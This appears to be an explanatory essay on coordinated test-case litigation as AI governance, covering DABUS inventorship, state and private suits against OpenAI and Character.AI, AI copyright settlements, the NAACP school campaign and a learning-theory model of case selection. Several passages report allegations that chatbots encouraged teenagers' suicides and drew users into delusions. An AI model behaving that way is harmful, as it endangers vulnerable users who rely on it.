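# Coordinated test cases in many jurisdictions as a tool of AI governance

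## What a test case is and which AI questions are open

A test case is a lawsuit brought mainly to obtain a ruling that will apply to people other than the parties. Lawyers have used the method for well over a century, with mixed results. Opponents of racial segregation in the United States arranged *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) and lost. The Supreme Court's ruling gave segregation a legal basis until the Court held it unlawful in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), another test case.

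Litigants now bring coordinated test cases about artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed patent applications that name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and the Artificial Inventor Project, a group of lawyers backing him, has taken the same applications to 18 jurisdictions. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states, including Iowa and Arizona, sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They accuse it of telling the public that its products are safe when they harm users, especially children. Each state filed in its own courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight share the same counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

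Thaler's patent applications are a purer test case than the states' lawsuit against OpenAI. The British patent office had already found his inventions new and useful, which ordinarily leads to a patent, when he raised a legal question by naming a machine as the inventor. His lawyers work unpaid. They document the hurdles they meet at each patent office, according to *AI Inventorship*, an overview by the law firm Sterne Kessler. The states want a ruling on the law, but they also seek civil penalties, damages and orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If Iowa won a ruling on what its consumer law requires of a chatbot, that ruling could also apply to other chatbot makers in Iowa, but Iowa would have reason to sue OpenAI even without that effect.

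Both efforts are impact litigation, also called strategic litigation, which is the use of lawsuits, usually by an organisation, to change law or policy. Both are also coordinated campaigns, in which a litigant or an alliance files a set of suits or complaints on one question in several jurisdictions, under common direction. Impact litigation need not involve a test case, since an organisation may sue to obtain internal documents or to force a settlement. *Policy in Action*, by the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, openly presents the suits the group helped to launch against OpenAI, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI as attempts to set precedents for how the legal system regulates AI.

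### Lawsuits that resemble test cases

An ordinary dispute, like a test case, can make law. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence because Ross had used material from Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters legal database, to build a rival research tool. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's main defence, and copyright owners who later sued AI companies could cite the ruling. Planning a test case lets its organisers choose the facts and, within limits, the court.

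Outsiders can't easily tell why a litigant is suing, and the motive matters because a litigant who wants money may drop the legal question as soon as the other side pays. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that thinks AI developers have the stronger copyright argument, suspects that the copyright suits against them are "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". If so, few of those plaintiffs are bringing test cases, even though their lawyers write as if they were.

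Mass injury claims look like a test-case campaign because the complaints are similar. On the day the eight states sued, Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, and its co-counsel filed four suits in San Francisco for people who say that OpenAI's products harmed them, in addition to a dozen earlier ones. The California courts have grouped many of these claims into one coordinated proceeding, but each plaintiff still has to prove a separate injury. In such proceedings, judges often pick a few claims for early trials, known as bellwether trials, to help both sides estimate the value of the rest. The verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs. The distinction between mass claims and test cases is blurry here because an advocacy organisation may want both compensation for its clients and a ruling on whether chatbot makers are liable at all.

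A class action is a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. The day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in California over the collection of children's data. If a court certifies the class, the judgment binds its members because the law treats them as part of the case. A test case affects people who had no part in it only through the authority of the ruling.

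### How far a ruling reaches

That authority lies in the holding, which is the court's answer to the legal question it had to resolve to decide the case. Remarks on other questions do not count, and holdings are often narrower than the headlines about them. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had produced false statements. *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), a short survey by two University of Florida students, reports that the court held that this output could not reasonably be understood as asserting facts. The court relied partly on the product's repeated disclaimers, so a chatbot maker that gave no such warnings might not get the same result.

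A holding is binding authority for courts that must follow it and persuasive authority for courts that may choose to. In the United States, a trial judge's ruling binds only the parties. A federal appeals court binds the federal trial courts in its region, and the Supreme Court binds every court on questions of federal law. Each state's highest court has the last word on that state's law, so a victory in Iowa under Iowa's consumer statute would be at most persuasive authority in Kansas.

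Trial rulings are also unreliable precedents. An Australian judge accepted an AI system as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal bench of the same court reversed the decision. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, had not infringed copyright by training Claude on books. According to CMS, a law firm that tracks such cases, the judge left the dispute over pirated copies for trial. The parties then settled, and the ruling remains a trial judge's view that other judges can adopt or ignore.

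A settlement is an agreement between the parties that ends a case, and it contains no holding. Chelle and Ahmad treat employers' liability for biased hiring software as close to established, citing the US government's case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. That case settled for a payment and promised reforms, so it is weak support for a legal rule, even a sensible one. Settlements can still change behaviour. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta, the only company required to adopt the measures, quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

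The effect of a test case also depends on the forum, meaning the court or regulator that hears it. In common-law countries such as England, the United States, Australia and India, the rulings of higher courts are themselves a source of law. In civil-law countries such as Germany, Brazil and Japan, the source is the code or statute, and in most cases a judgment formally binds only the parties. Lower courts there usually follow the top court anyway, because it would otherwise overturn their rulings. The two systems therefore treat top-court rulings more similarly in practice than in formal law, and a single trial ruling counts for little in either.

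Regulators decide one file at a time and courts can overrule them, but they have wide influence because they handle so many files. A patent office handles every application in its country, so a position in its guidelines governs thousands of applicants who never go to court. In *Beyond Regulation*, Assunção (2025) counts judges, data protection authorities and administrative tribunals together as makers of AI rules. This fairly describes who shapes practice, but it overlooks the difference between a rule that a court can strike down next year and one that only a legislature can change.

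### When a question is settled

A settled question is a legal question whose answer courts, regulators and the affected parties treat as fixed. A campaign can get there in four steps:

1. A court or regulator decides the question between the parties.
2. The decision becomes binding on others within one jurisdiction, usually because an appeal court gave it and no higher court overturned it.
3. Courts and regulators in other jurisdictions reach the same answer, which is called convergence.
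4. Legislators leave the answer standing, and the people and companies it governs plan around it instead of fighting it.

The four steps can happen in a different order. A legislature can settle a question by statute before any court rules on it, or undo a ruling that a top court has just made. Some campaigns also don't need all four steps. A state that cares only about its own residents can stop once its highest court has ruled and its legislature has left the ruling in place, while Thaler, who wants patents in many countries, needs most of those countries to agree.

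### The open questions about AI

The question of whether an AI system can be an inventor has progressed furthest. Patent law in the United States, the European Union and India still requires a human inventor, and *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) describes new guidelines that let people claim patents on work they did with AI's help. How much the human must do is still open, because German and Swiss courts require only that a person caused the invention to be made, while US law requires that a person conceived it.

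The law that applies when a chatbot's output harms someone depends on whether that output is a product or protected speech. The maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took care, while the First Amendment to the US Constitution sharply limits liability for speech. The Garcia case concerned a death that the family blamed on a Character.AI chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims of negligence and failure to warn go ahead and was reluctant to extend speech protection to the output so early in the case. The parties have since agreed to settle, which leaves the constitutional question open.

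The most heavily litigated of these questions is whether training an AI model on other people's work infringes copyright. In the United States, the answer depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. Publishers answer that the copying yields products that compete with their own. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties to about a dozen combined cases asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the matter without a trial, and that he has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. A parallel question in data protection law is whether a developer may collect personal data from the web to train a model without asking the people concerned.

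Another open question is when companies are liable for their safety claims. Consumer protection statutes forbid deceptive statements, so a company that calls its chatbot safe while knowing otherwise may be liable. But courts tend to excuse vague boasts that no reasonable customer would rely on, so much will depend on whether phrases such as "trustworthy and reliable", which the states attribute to OpenAI, count as such boasts. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. Some of the states' demands go well beyond advertising and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown.

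Finally, it is unclear how far US states may regulate AI developers. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and state legislators introduced 1,080 AI bills in 2025, according to Chelle and Ahmad, though most did not become law. Developers can argue that federal law displaces a state law (preemption), that the state law burdens trade between states, or that it forces them to speak.

### How much AI litigation there is

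The most detailed current count is in *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026). Yu and Hutson searched the US government's repository of federal court opinions in April 2026 and kept 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. The number has more than doubled since 2023. In 217 of the opinions, the issue was the use of AI in the legal process itself, typically a filing written with a chatbot. Of the other 342, 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection and 38 injuries or other harmful conduct, and the rest concerned discrimination and competition. Companies were defendants in 265 of the 342, and governments were plaintiffs in only 21. Yu and Hutson also looked for disputes over certifying AI systems as safe and found none.

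Counting opinions is an imprecise way to count cases, because one lawsuit can produce several opinions and many produce none. The count also leaves out state courts, and therefore the eight suits against OpenAI. For these reasons, George Washington University's *DAIL*, a database of AI litigation, starts from the complaint. Anyone who waits for published decisions may be "a year or two behind", one of its creators said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI*.

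There are fewer AI cases than the news might suggest. The consulting firm J.S. Held had tracked 468 AI disputes by the end of September 2026, 115 of them begun that year, according to EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). In March, J.S. Held (2026) put the American share at 93 per cent. The firm is American, which probably explains part of that share, since Assunção had found 500 cases and administrative rulings in 39 countries and jurisdictions by May 2025.

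On the available figures, copyright suits are growing fastest. The *Map of AI copyright lawsuits* on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World showed 85 US suits against AI companies in late February 2026 and 27 in the rest of the world. Six months later, the blog's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 US suits. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) lists eight more AI copyright suits filed that month. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts every suit filed, even if a judge later merges it with others, so the number of separate legal contests is smaller. Few of these cases have been decided, and by mid-February 2026 the blog knew of only seven decisions worldwide on AI training. Final judgments are also scarce outside copyright. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of how plaintiffs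 obtain evidence against AI companies, had to draw on older cases about automated decision systems because most AI litigation had not yet reached a final judgment.

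## How litigants choose and order their cases

Only the rulings of higher courts bind people who were not parties to the case, so the organisers of a campaign must decide which of their cases should reach such a court, and in what order. American lawyers still learn how to do this from the campaign against segregated schools that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) ran from 1930 to 1954.

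### The NAACP's campaign against segregated schools

In *Plessy* the Supreme Court had accepted segregation on the understanding that the separate facilities were equal, but in Southern schools they almost never were. Nathan Margold, a lawyer whom the NAACP hired in 1930 to plan its campaign, advised in a report the next year against the obvious response of suing school districts for equal spending. The South had thousands of districts, each suit would have to prove the inequality again, and a district that lost could go back to its old budget a few years later. Margold proposed to challenge segregation as the Southern states practised it. Their laws required separate schools but did nothing to ensure equal ones, and he argued that such a system was unconstitutional even if a truly equal one would not be. A court could accept this argument without overruling *Plessy*.

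The NAACP never carried out the plan in that form. The foundation that had promised to pay for it lost much of its money in the Depression. Charles Hamilton Houston, who had run Howard University's law school, took charge of the campaign in 1935 and chose a narrower target, graduate and professional schools. Most Southern states had none for black students, so the lawyers didn't have to measure how unequal the schools were. Building a second law school for a handful of applicants would be expensive, and judges knew from experience what a law school offers. Houston also expected white voters to object less to a few black adults in graduate programs than to integrated primary schools.

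The first victory had little effect outside Maryland. In 1936 the state's highest court ordered the state university's law school to admit Donald Murray. Maryland did not appeal to the US Supreme Court, and the NAACP could not, because it had won. To get a national ruling, Houston first had to lose in a state court, which he did in Missouri.

The University of Missouri's law school rejected Lloyd Gaines because he was black, and Missouri offered to pay his fees in a neighbouring state. In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a state must provide equal education within its own borders, even if few black students sought it, because the right belonged to each person individually. The ruling left Missouri free to open a separate law school for black students.

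Ada Sipuel's lawyers used both points against Oklahoma, which had no law school for black students and did not plan to build one for a single applicant. In *Sipuel v. Board of Regents* (1948), the Court ruled four days after the hearing that Oklahoma must provide her with a legal education as soon as it did for anyone else. Oklahoma then opened a makeshift law school in rooms at the state capitol. The Court declined to consider whether that was good enough, because her original suit had not raised the question. States now had to provide separate schools at once, and in practice these were poor, so the next plaintiffs could ask a court to compare them with the white schools.

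By the time Heman Sweatt's case against the University of Texas, *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), reached the Supreme Court, Texas had built a law school for black students with five full-time professors and about 16,500 books, against 16 professors and 65,000 books at the university's law school. The Court also considered differences that Texas could not remove by spending more on the separate school: the reputation of the faculty, the influence of the alumni, the school's prestige, and Sweatt's separation from the racial groups that made up 85 per cent of the state's population, including most of the lawyers, judges and jurors he would work with.

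On the same day as *Sweatt v. Painter*, the Court decided *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents*, in which a Black student had the same books and teachers as his white classmates. Oklahoma had admitted George McLaurin to a doctoral course in education but made him sit apart in the classroom, the library and the cafeteria. The Court held that this impaired his ability to study and to exchange views with other students, so separation alone could amount to inequality. It did not reconsider *Plessy* in either case.

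After these rulings Thurgood Marshall, Houston's former student, who now led the NAACP's lawyers, stopped taking school cases that asked only for equal facilities. Suits from Kansas, South Carolina, Virginia, Delaware and the District of Columbia reached the Supreme Court together. The Kansas case, *Brown*, was valuable because the trial judges had found Topeka's black and white schools substantially equal, so the Court could not rule for the parents on the basis of unequal facilities alone. South Carolina had also weakened that basis for a ruling by starting a large school building programme in the hope of saving segregation. In 1954 the Court found that the intangible factors from *Sweatt* and *McLaurin* applied with more force to children, and held that separate schools are inherently unequal. Southern states resisted the ruling for more than a decade.

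The campaign was less orderly than it looks in hindsight. The legal historian Mark Tushnet, in *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education* (1987), found that money, staff and the supply of willing plaintiffs shaped it as much as any plan. The Virginia case began with a pupils' strike that the NAACP's lawyers had not organised. Still, in each important case from 1938 on, the lawyers asked the Supreme Court for a step that its previous ruling had made hard to refuse.

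### Why defendants settle the cases they expect to lose

Southern universities could have avoided these precedents by quietly admitting each applicant who sued. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why many defendants do something similar. He distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, such as a person hurt in a car crash, from "repeat players", such as the insurance company on the other side. Both care about the result of the current case, but a repeat player also cares about the rule that will govern its future cases. It can therefore "play for rules" by settling the cases it expects to lose and taking those it expects to win to judgment and through appeals.

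Suppose an insurer faces ten claims that raise the same legal question, and its lawyers expect to lose four of them. It settles those four with the claimants, who are usually glad to have the money, and fights the other six. Later courts will find precedents that mostly favour the insurer, even if every judge was impartial.

Galanter's strategy works only if the repeat player can predict results and settle without giving up much. Settling was hard for the Southern states because admitting even one black student to a university meant giving up the principle they were defending. Maryland came closest to the strategy when it accepted defeat in its own courts. Most defendants in AI cases are companies, and a company that can settle with a payment is much better placed to keep a bad case away from an appeal court.

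Galanter thought that one-shotters could reduce their disadvantage by organising, as the NAACP did, since an organisation can litigate for favourable rules on behalf of people who will never sue twice. But an organisation does not own its clients' claims, and a defendant can offer a settlement directly to the client.

### A mathematical model of choosing cases

In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) model the choice of cases as a problem in learning theory, the mathematics of inferring rules from examples. Their model has three actors. A high court applies a fixed rule, f\*, to every case that reaches it. A lower court decides all other cases by its own rule, f, which it infers from the high court's past decisions by a fixed method. A strategic litigator knows both f\* and the lower court's method, and wants lower courts to decide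 by a rule g.

The litigator brings cases to the high court only to add precedents, and is indifferent to who wins them. The aim is to choose the cases that minimise

Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)],

the probability that the lower court decides a future case x differently from how the litigator would like.

Each case is a point whose position represents its facts. In the one-dimensional variant, the points lie on a line, and the lower court decides a new case the way the high court decided the most similar earlier case. In the other variant, a case can have any number of features, and the lower court draws a straight boundary between the cases plaintiffs won and those they lost, as far as possible from the nearest case on either side. Computer scientists call this method a support vector machine.

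In a simple example of the one-dimensional variant, claims against chatbot makers range from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the chatbot encouraged the harm. The high court would rule for plaintiffs from 0.6 upwards, while the litigator wants them to win from 0.4 upwards. The high court has decided two cases so far, a loss for the plaintiff at 0.1 and a win at 0.9. The lower court draws its dividing line halfway between the closest loss and the closest win.

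| Cases the high court has decided | Lower court rules for plaintiffs from |
|---|---|
| Loss at 0.1, win at 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus a win at 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a loss at 0.5 | 0.6 |

The litigator would lose a case with a claim of strength 0.4, because the high court would reject it. A case at 0.7 wins and moves the lower court's line to exactly where the litigator wants it, so the lower court now rules for plaintiffs whom the high court would have turned away. If someone then brings a case at 0.5 and loses, the line jumps to 0.6, and no later case can bring it all the way back. The weakest claim that the high court would accept is at 0.6, and winning that case would lower the line only to 0.55.

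So a litigator can sometimes induce a rule that the high court would not apply, but cannot change how the high court decides any case or make the lower court contradict a precedent. For the variant with many features, Dutz and colleagues identify exactly which goals are achievable when the litigator can bring any case. If the boundaries of f\* and g cross, the litigator can induce g as long as the two rules point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, no precedent lies where they disagree, and none lies on g's boundary. If the boundaries are parallel and the rules point the same way, every precedent must lie at least as far from g's boundary as f\*'s boundary does. Two cases are always enough to induce an achievable goal, one win and one loss at equal distances on either side of g's boundary. A litigator who must choose from a limited pool of real disputes never needs more than d + 1 of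 them.

Dutz and colleagues show that a litigator can benefit from bringing a case that is certain to lose. For example, a lower court might rule for every plaintiff, while a litigator, perhaps an industry group, wants nearly all of them to lose. The high court would reject only the few claims that the litigator considers good. If the litigator brings one of those and loses, the lower court will start to reject every claim, which is close to what the litigator wanted. They also show that always choosing the case that helps most at the moment can cause permanent damage. In some situations, any single case makes matters worse and only several together bring an improvement, so the litigator has to plan the whole set in advance.

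The NAACP had a harder task, because it needed the Supreme Court to change its own rule. An extension of the model comes closer to this situation. In it, the high court's views have changed since it set some of its precedents, but it discards an old one only when it cannot reconcile a new case with the existing set. The Supreme Court acted in much the same way. In 1950 it ruled for Sweatt and McLaurin on grounds that left *Plessy* standing, but in 1954 it could not rule for the Topeka parents on such grounds, because Topeka's schools were equal.

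Dutz and colleagues warn that a model this simple may not apply to real American courts. In the model, the litigator can predict every decision, the high court gives no reasons, nobody else brings cases, and defendants cannot settle. For AI campaigns, the most serious omissions are probably rival cases and settlements, since both have already determined which questions courts could rule on.

### What filing widely can achieve

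The litigator in the model faces one high court. A coordinated campaign can put the same question to many courts, and the benefit depends on how independently they decide. If nine courts decide independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of ruling for the campaign, the chance that all nine reject the claim is 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one win is about 87 per cent. If all nine rule alike because they read the same statute the same way or copy the first ruling, the chance of a win is still 20 per cent.

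Both campaigns can expect an average of 1.8 wins out of nine. Independence makes at least one win more likely but makes winning in most courts less likely. Nine independent courts would give the campaign a majority, five wins or more, only about 2 per cent of the time, while nine courts that all rule alike would do so 20 per cent of the time. A campaign for convergence therefore benefits when courts follow one another, while a campaign that needs only one win benefits when they rule independently. Real courts fall somewhere in between. If the nine were equally likely to be fully independent or fully alike, the probability of at least one win would be about 53 per cent.

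Filing widely also produces losses, about seven on average in this example. Each loss is an adverse precedent in its own jurisdiction and an argument for the defence elsewhere. Filing in sequence lets organisers stop or change the argument after an early loss. Filing everywhere on the same day is faster and makes it harder for a defendant to choose which court rules first, but organisers lose the chance to adjust.

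### The chatbot-harm suits

The private suits over harm from chatbots are a good test of these ideas, because the organisations behind them want precedents as well as compensation for the plaintiffs. Meetali Jain, founder of Tech Justice Law, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in *Social media on steroids* (2026) that about 250 people had approached the group since May 2024 about harms they blame on chatbots. The group could therefore be selective, and by October 2026 it and its partners had filed about 16 suits against OpenAI.

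Megan Garcia filed the first case in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes the group's work as an expert consultant to her lawyers, briefing them on how the product worked. As in Houston's law school cases, the facts gave a judge little reason to hesitate. The user was a child, the company had rated its app as suitable for 12-year-olds, and the conversations were on record.

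Character.AI and its co-defendants, including Google, asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. They argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output as speech, and that product liability law did not cover the app because it was a service. Conway agreed in her *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the defendants had only compared chatbots with video games and social media, without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech.

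Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas or words it expressed, which courts do not usually treat as products. The design choices Garcia complained about included the failure to check users' ages and the human mannerisms that the company had given its characters. Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged that the defendants owed a duty of care and that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI. She dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

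Campaigners have read more into the order than it contains. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* presents it as a conclusion that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech, but Judge Conway did not conclude that. The Center for Humane Technology credits her with piercing the corporate veil to keep the company's founders in the case. She actually allowed Garcia to look for evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them, and let them raise their objection again after 90 days. The law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of the ruling, stressed its provisional wording in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Judges in other courts can read the order for themselves, so the exaggeration probably matters more in fundraising and the press than in litigation.

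Character.AI and Google asked to appeal the speech question immediately to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. A defendant who fails to get a case dismissed normally has to wait until the case ends to appeal, as the free-speech organisation FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, but a judge can permit an earlier appeal on a debatable question that might shorten the case. FIRE supported the request, as did the trade groups NetChoice (2025) and the Chamber of Progress in a joint brief. Garcia's lawyers opposed it, arguing that the speech questions might be important but that answering them would do little to advance a negligence and wrongful-death case, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Family* (2025). Conway refused permission in July 2025, partly because the case would continue even if the appeal succeeded, as MLex's *Character.AI,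 Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports.

In January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other suits, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the terms were not available. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts the defendants with the social media companies, which were about to go to trial over similar claims. The choice to settle fits Galanter's account. The defendants faced a sympathetic plaintiff and an unfavourable order, and had no early appeal, so they settled, and no appeal court ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

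The campaign's influence outside court is harder to measure. The Center for Humane Technology points to a Texas investigation of Character.AI, chatbot bills in seven states in 2025, and Garcia's testimony to a Senate hearing that September. It says the bills directly reflect the lawsuits, although legislators may also have been responding to news coverage. In autumn 2025, while the suit was pending and the law remained unsettled, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, possibly because of the litigation.

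The organisers have had much less control over the order of cases against OpenAI. A separate law firm, Edelson (2026), filed the first wrongful-death suit against the company in August 2025, for the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Tech Justice Law and its partner, the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits on one day that November, for six adults and a teenager, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs included people who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions, such as Jacob Irwin, 31, who came to believe he had found a way to bend time. On the scale in the example above, the campaign was moving from its strongest facts towards weaker ones, without an appeal ruling on the strong ones.

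The coordinated proceeding in California covered 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free it from the strict standards of product liability. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in July that they expected 50 or more suits, and Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

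Other plaintiffs are bringing cases on facts that the organisers might not have chosen. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that people who had been at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 2 September 2026. A woman is also suing in Florida over a shooting at a university there, and Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's answer that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. These plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers whom its user later harmed, which is harder than showing that it owed one to the user. A narrow ruling on the duty to warn would not affect the suicide cases, but a broad ruling, for instance that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, would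 have the same effect on them as the loss at 0.5 had in the example.

### A settlement that kept a question from the appeal courts

A settlement can also preserve a ruling that the defendant likes, as it did in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' suit over the training of Claude. Judge William Alsup had called training on lawfully acquired books "quintessentially transformative", and therefore fair use, but had held that downloading and keeping pirated copies was a separate infringement. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

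US copyright law gave both sides reason to settle. Damages can range from $750 to $150,000 per work, depending on how deliberate the infringement was. For 500,000 works, the minimum is $375 million and the maximum $75 billion. By settling, Anthropic removed a risk it might not have survived, and the authors received four times the minimum without the delay and danger of a trial and an appeal.

By settling, both sides gave up the chance of an appeal ruling that would have bound other courts. The authors could have asked the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours to reverse Alsup on training, and Anthropic could have asked it to reverse him on piracy. The trial court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, and in late August Ryan and colleagues noted that no federal appeals court had yet decided whether AI training is fair use. The questions may still reach a higher court,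 because about 350 authors left the settlement, some to sue on their own, and the plaintiffs in a similar case against Meta are seeking an appeal over piracy.

*Bartz* does not fit Galanter's pattern neatly, because the trial judge had already ruled against Anthropic on piracy when the company settled. Anthropic could not seek a better rule on that point without risking the whole company. Even a repeat player will give up the chance of a favorable rule when the stakes in one case are large enough.

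### The client's interest and the cause

Professional rules in American states require lawyers to respect a client's decision on whether to settle. A lawyer who advises a grieving parent to refuse a good offer because the movement needs an appeal ruling is serving the movement rather than the client. Both interests are present in Tech Justice Law's suit against OpenAI for the family of the teenager Amaurie Lacey, which seeks damages, a court order and, according to Tech Justice Law, recognition that AI companies are responsible for the harm their products cause. OpenAI could agree to the first two privately, but only a court can make the third a rule for others.

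The conflict between a plaintiff's interests and the cause's is not always so sharp. Garcia's side opposed an early appeal, which would have delayed her case and might have set a precedent in three states that chatbot output is speech. An organiser who feared that precedent would have agreed with her, though one who wanted binding authority whatever the risk would have welcomed the appeal.

Clients can also suffer worse harm than a delayed payment. In the South Carolina school case, Harry Briggs, the first-named plaintiff, lost his job at a petrol station. Lloyd Gaines disappeared in 1939, and his case ended before the NAACP could test whether Missouri's new separate law school was equal to the old one. The lawyers had to wait more than a decade for a ruling on a similar question, in *Sweatt*.

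Derrick Bell, a law professor who had worked on school cases for the NAACP, argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that civil-rights lawyers kept demanding racially balanced schools after many black parents had come to care more about the quality of their children's schools. In his account, the lawyers answered to donors and to their own ideals, and a class of thousands of families could not easily instruct them. His criticism is strongest where there are many clients and the funding comes from elsewhere, as in much impact litigation. It applies less to a case like Thaler's, where the claimant himself cares about the rule.

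Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing clients who want a ruling and explaining at the start what they may have to give up to get one. They can also bring enough cases that no single settlement ends the campaign. In Topeka, 13 parents sued together, and the Supreme Court could have ruled on four other cases if theirs had failed. Bringing many cases gives less protection against a wealthy company. Character.AI and Google settled five suits at about the same time. OpenAI would have to pay many more families to do the same in San Francisco, but it could still pay those with the strongest claims and fight the rest.

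## How litigants choose where to file

Plaintiffs' lawyers decide where each case begins. Someone in Ohio who blames ChatGPT for an injury could sue in an Ohio state court, in a federal court there, or in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the same facts might lead to a different result in each. Lawyers call the search for the most favourable court forum shopping. Courts limit it by requiring the place to have some connection to the defendant or the harm, but a widely used product has connections to many places.

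### What the forum decides

Courts often apply local law, so the choice of court can determine which rules apply. In 1980 Kathy Keeton, a magazine publisher who lived in New York, sued *Hustler* for libel in New Hampshire. She had no real ties to the state, but it was the only one where the time limit for her claim had not run out. The US Supreme Court let her case go ahead in 1984 and compared her choice to the ordinary strategy of plaintiffs who look for favourable rules or sympathetic local people. State governments have less choice, since Iowa's attorney general, for example, can enforce Iowa's consumer law but not that of Kansas.

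The forum also determines who decides the case and what the winner gets. Juries decide most American damages claims, while judges decide civil cases in Germany and nearly all of those in England. A federal civil jury must normally be unanimous, but in a California state court nine of 12 jurors are enough. A copyright owner who wins in Germany can get an injunction almost as a matter of course. An American judge must weigh several factors before granting one, but can award far more money than the owner lost.

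The appeal route is the most important factor in choosing a court for a test case. If a state's highest court has not ruled on a question of state law, a federal judge must predict how it would rule, and the state's own courts can ignore the prediction. In Garcia's case against Character.AI, Judge Conway, a federal judge applying Florida law, treated the app as a product, but even a federal appeals ruling could not have made that view binding on Florida's courts. A campaign to change state law therefore needs a state court, while one seeking a First Amendment ruling can use either system, because the US Supreme Court can review both.

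Speed matters too, especially to a plaintiff who wants to stop a company from doing something. Defendants can often delay a case by disputing whether it belongs in that court.

### How OpenAI moved Florida's case and lost it again

A defendant in an American state court can sometimes move the case to federal court (removal). If the federal judge finds that the case does not belong there, the judge sends it back (remand). Removal is possible when the claim arises under federal law, or when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A defendant cannot use the second ground against a state government, because a state is not a citizen of any state. A company sued in its home state cannot use it either, which helps explain why Tech Justice Law and its partners file their ChatGPT cases in California.

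Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the state court for Highlands County. All ten counts were under Florida law, but one relied partly on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law requiring parental consent before a website collects data from children under 13. Florida argued that violating COPPA is also unfair under the state's consumer statute. OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July. It argued that this count brought the whole case under federal jurisdiction, and that applying COPPA to AI research services raised a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

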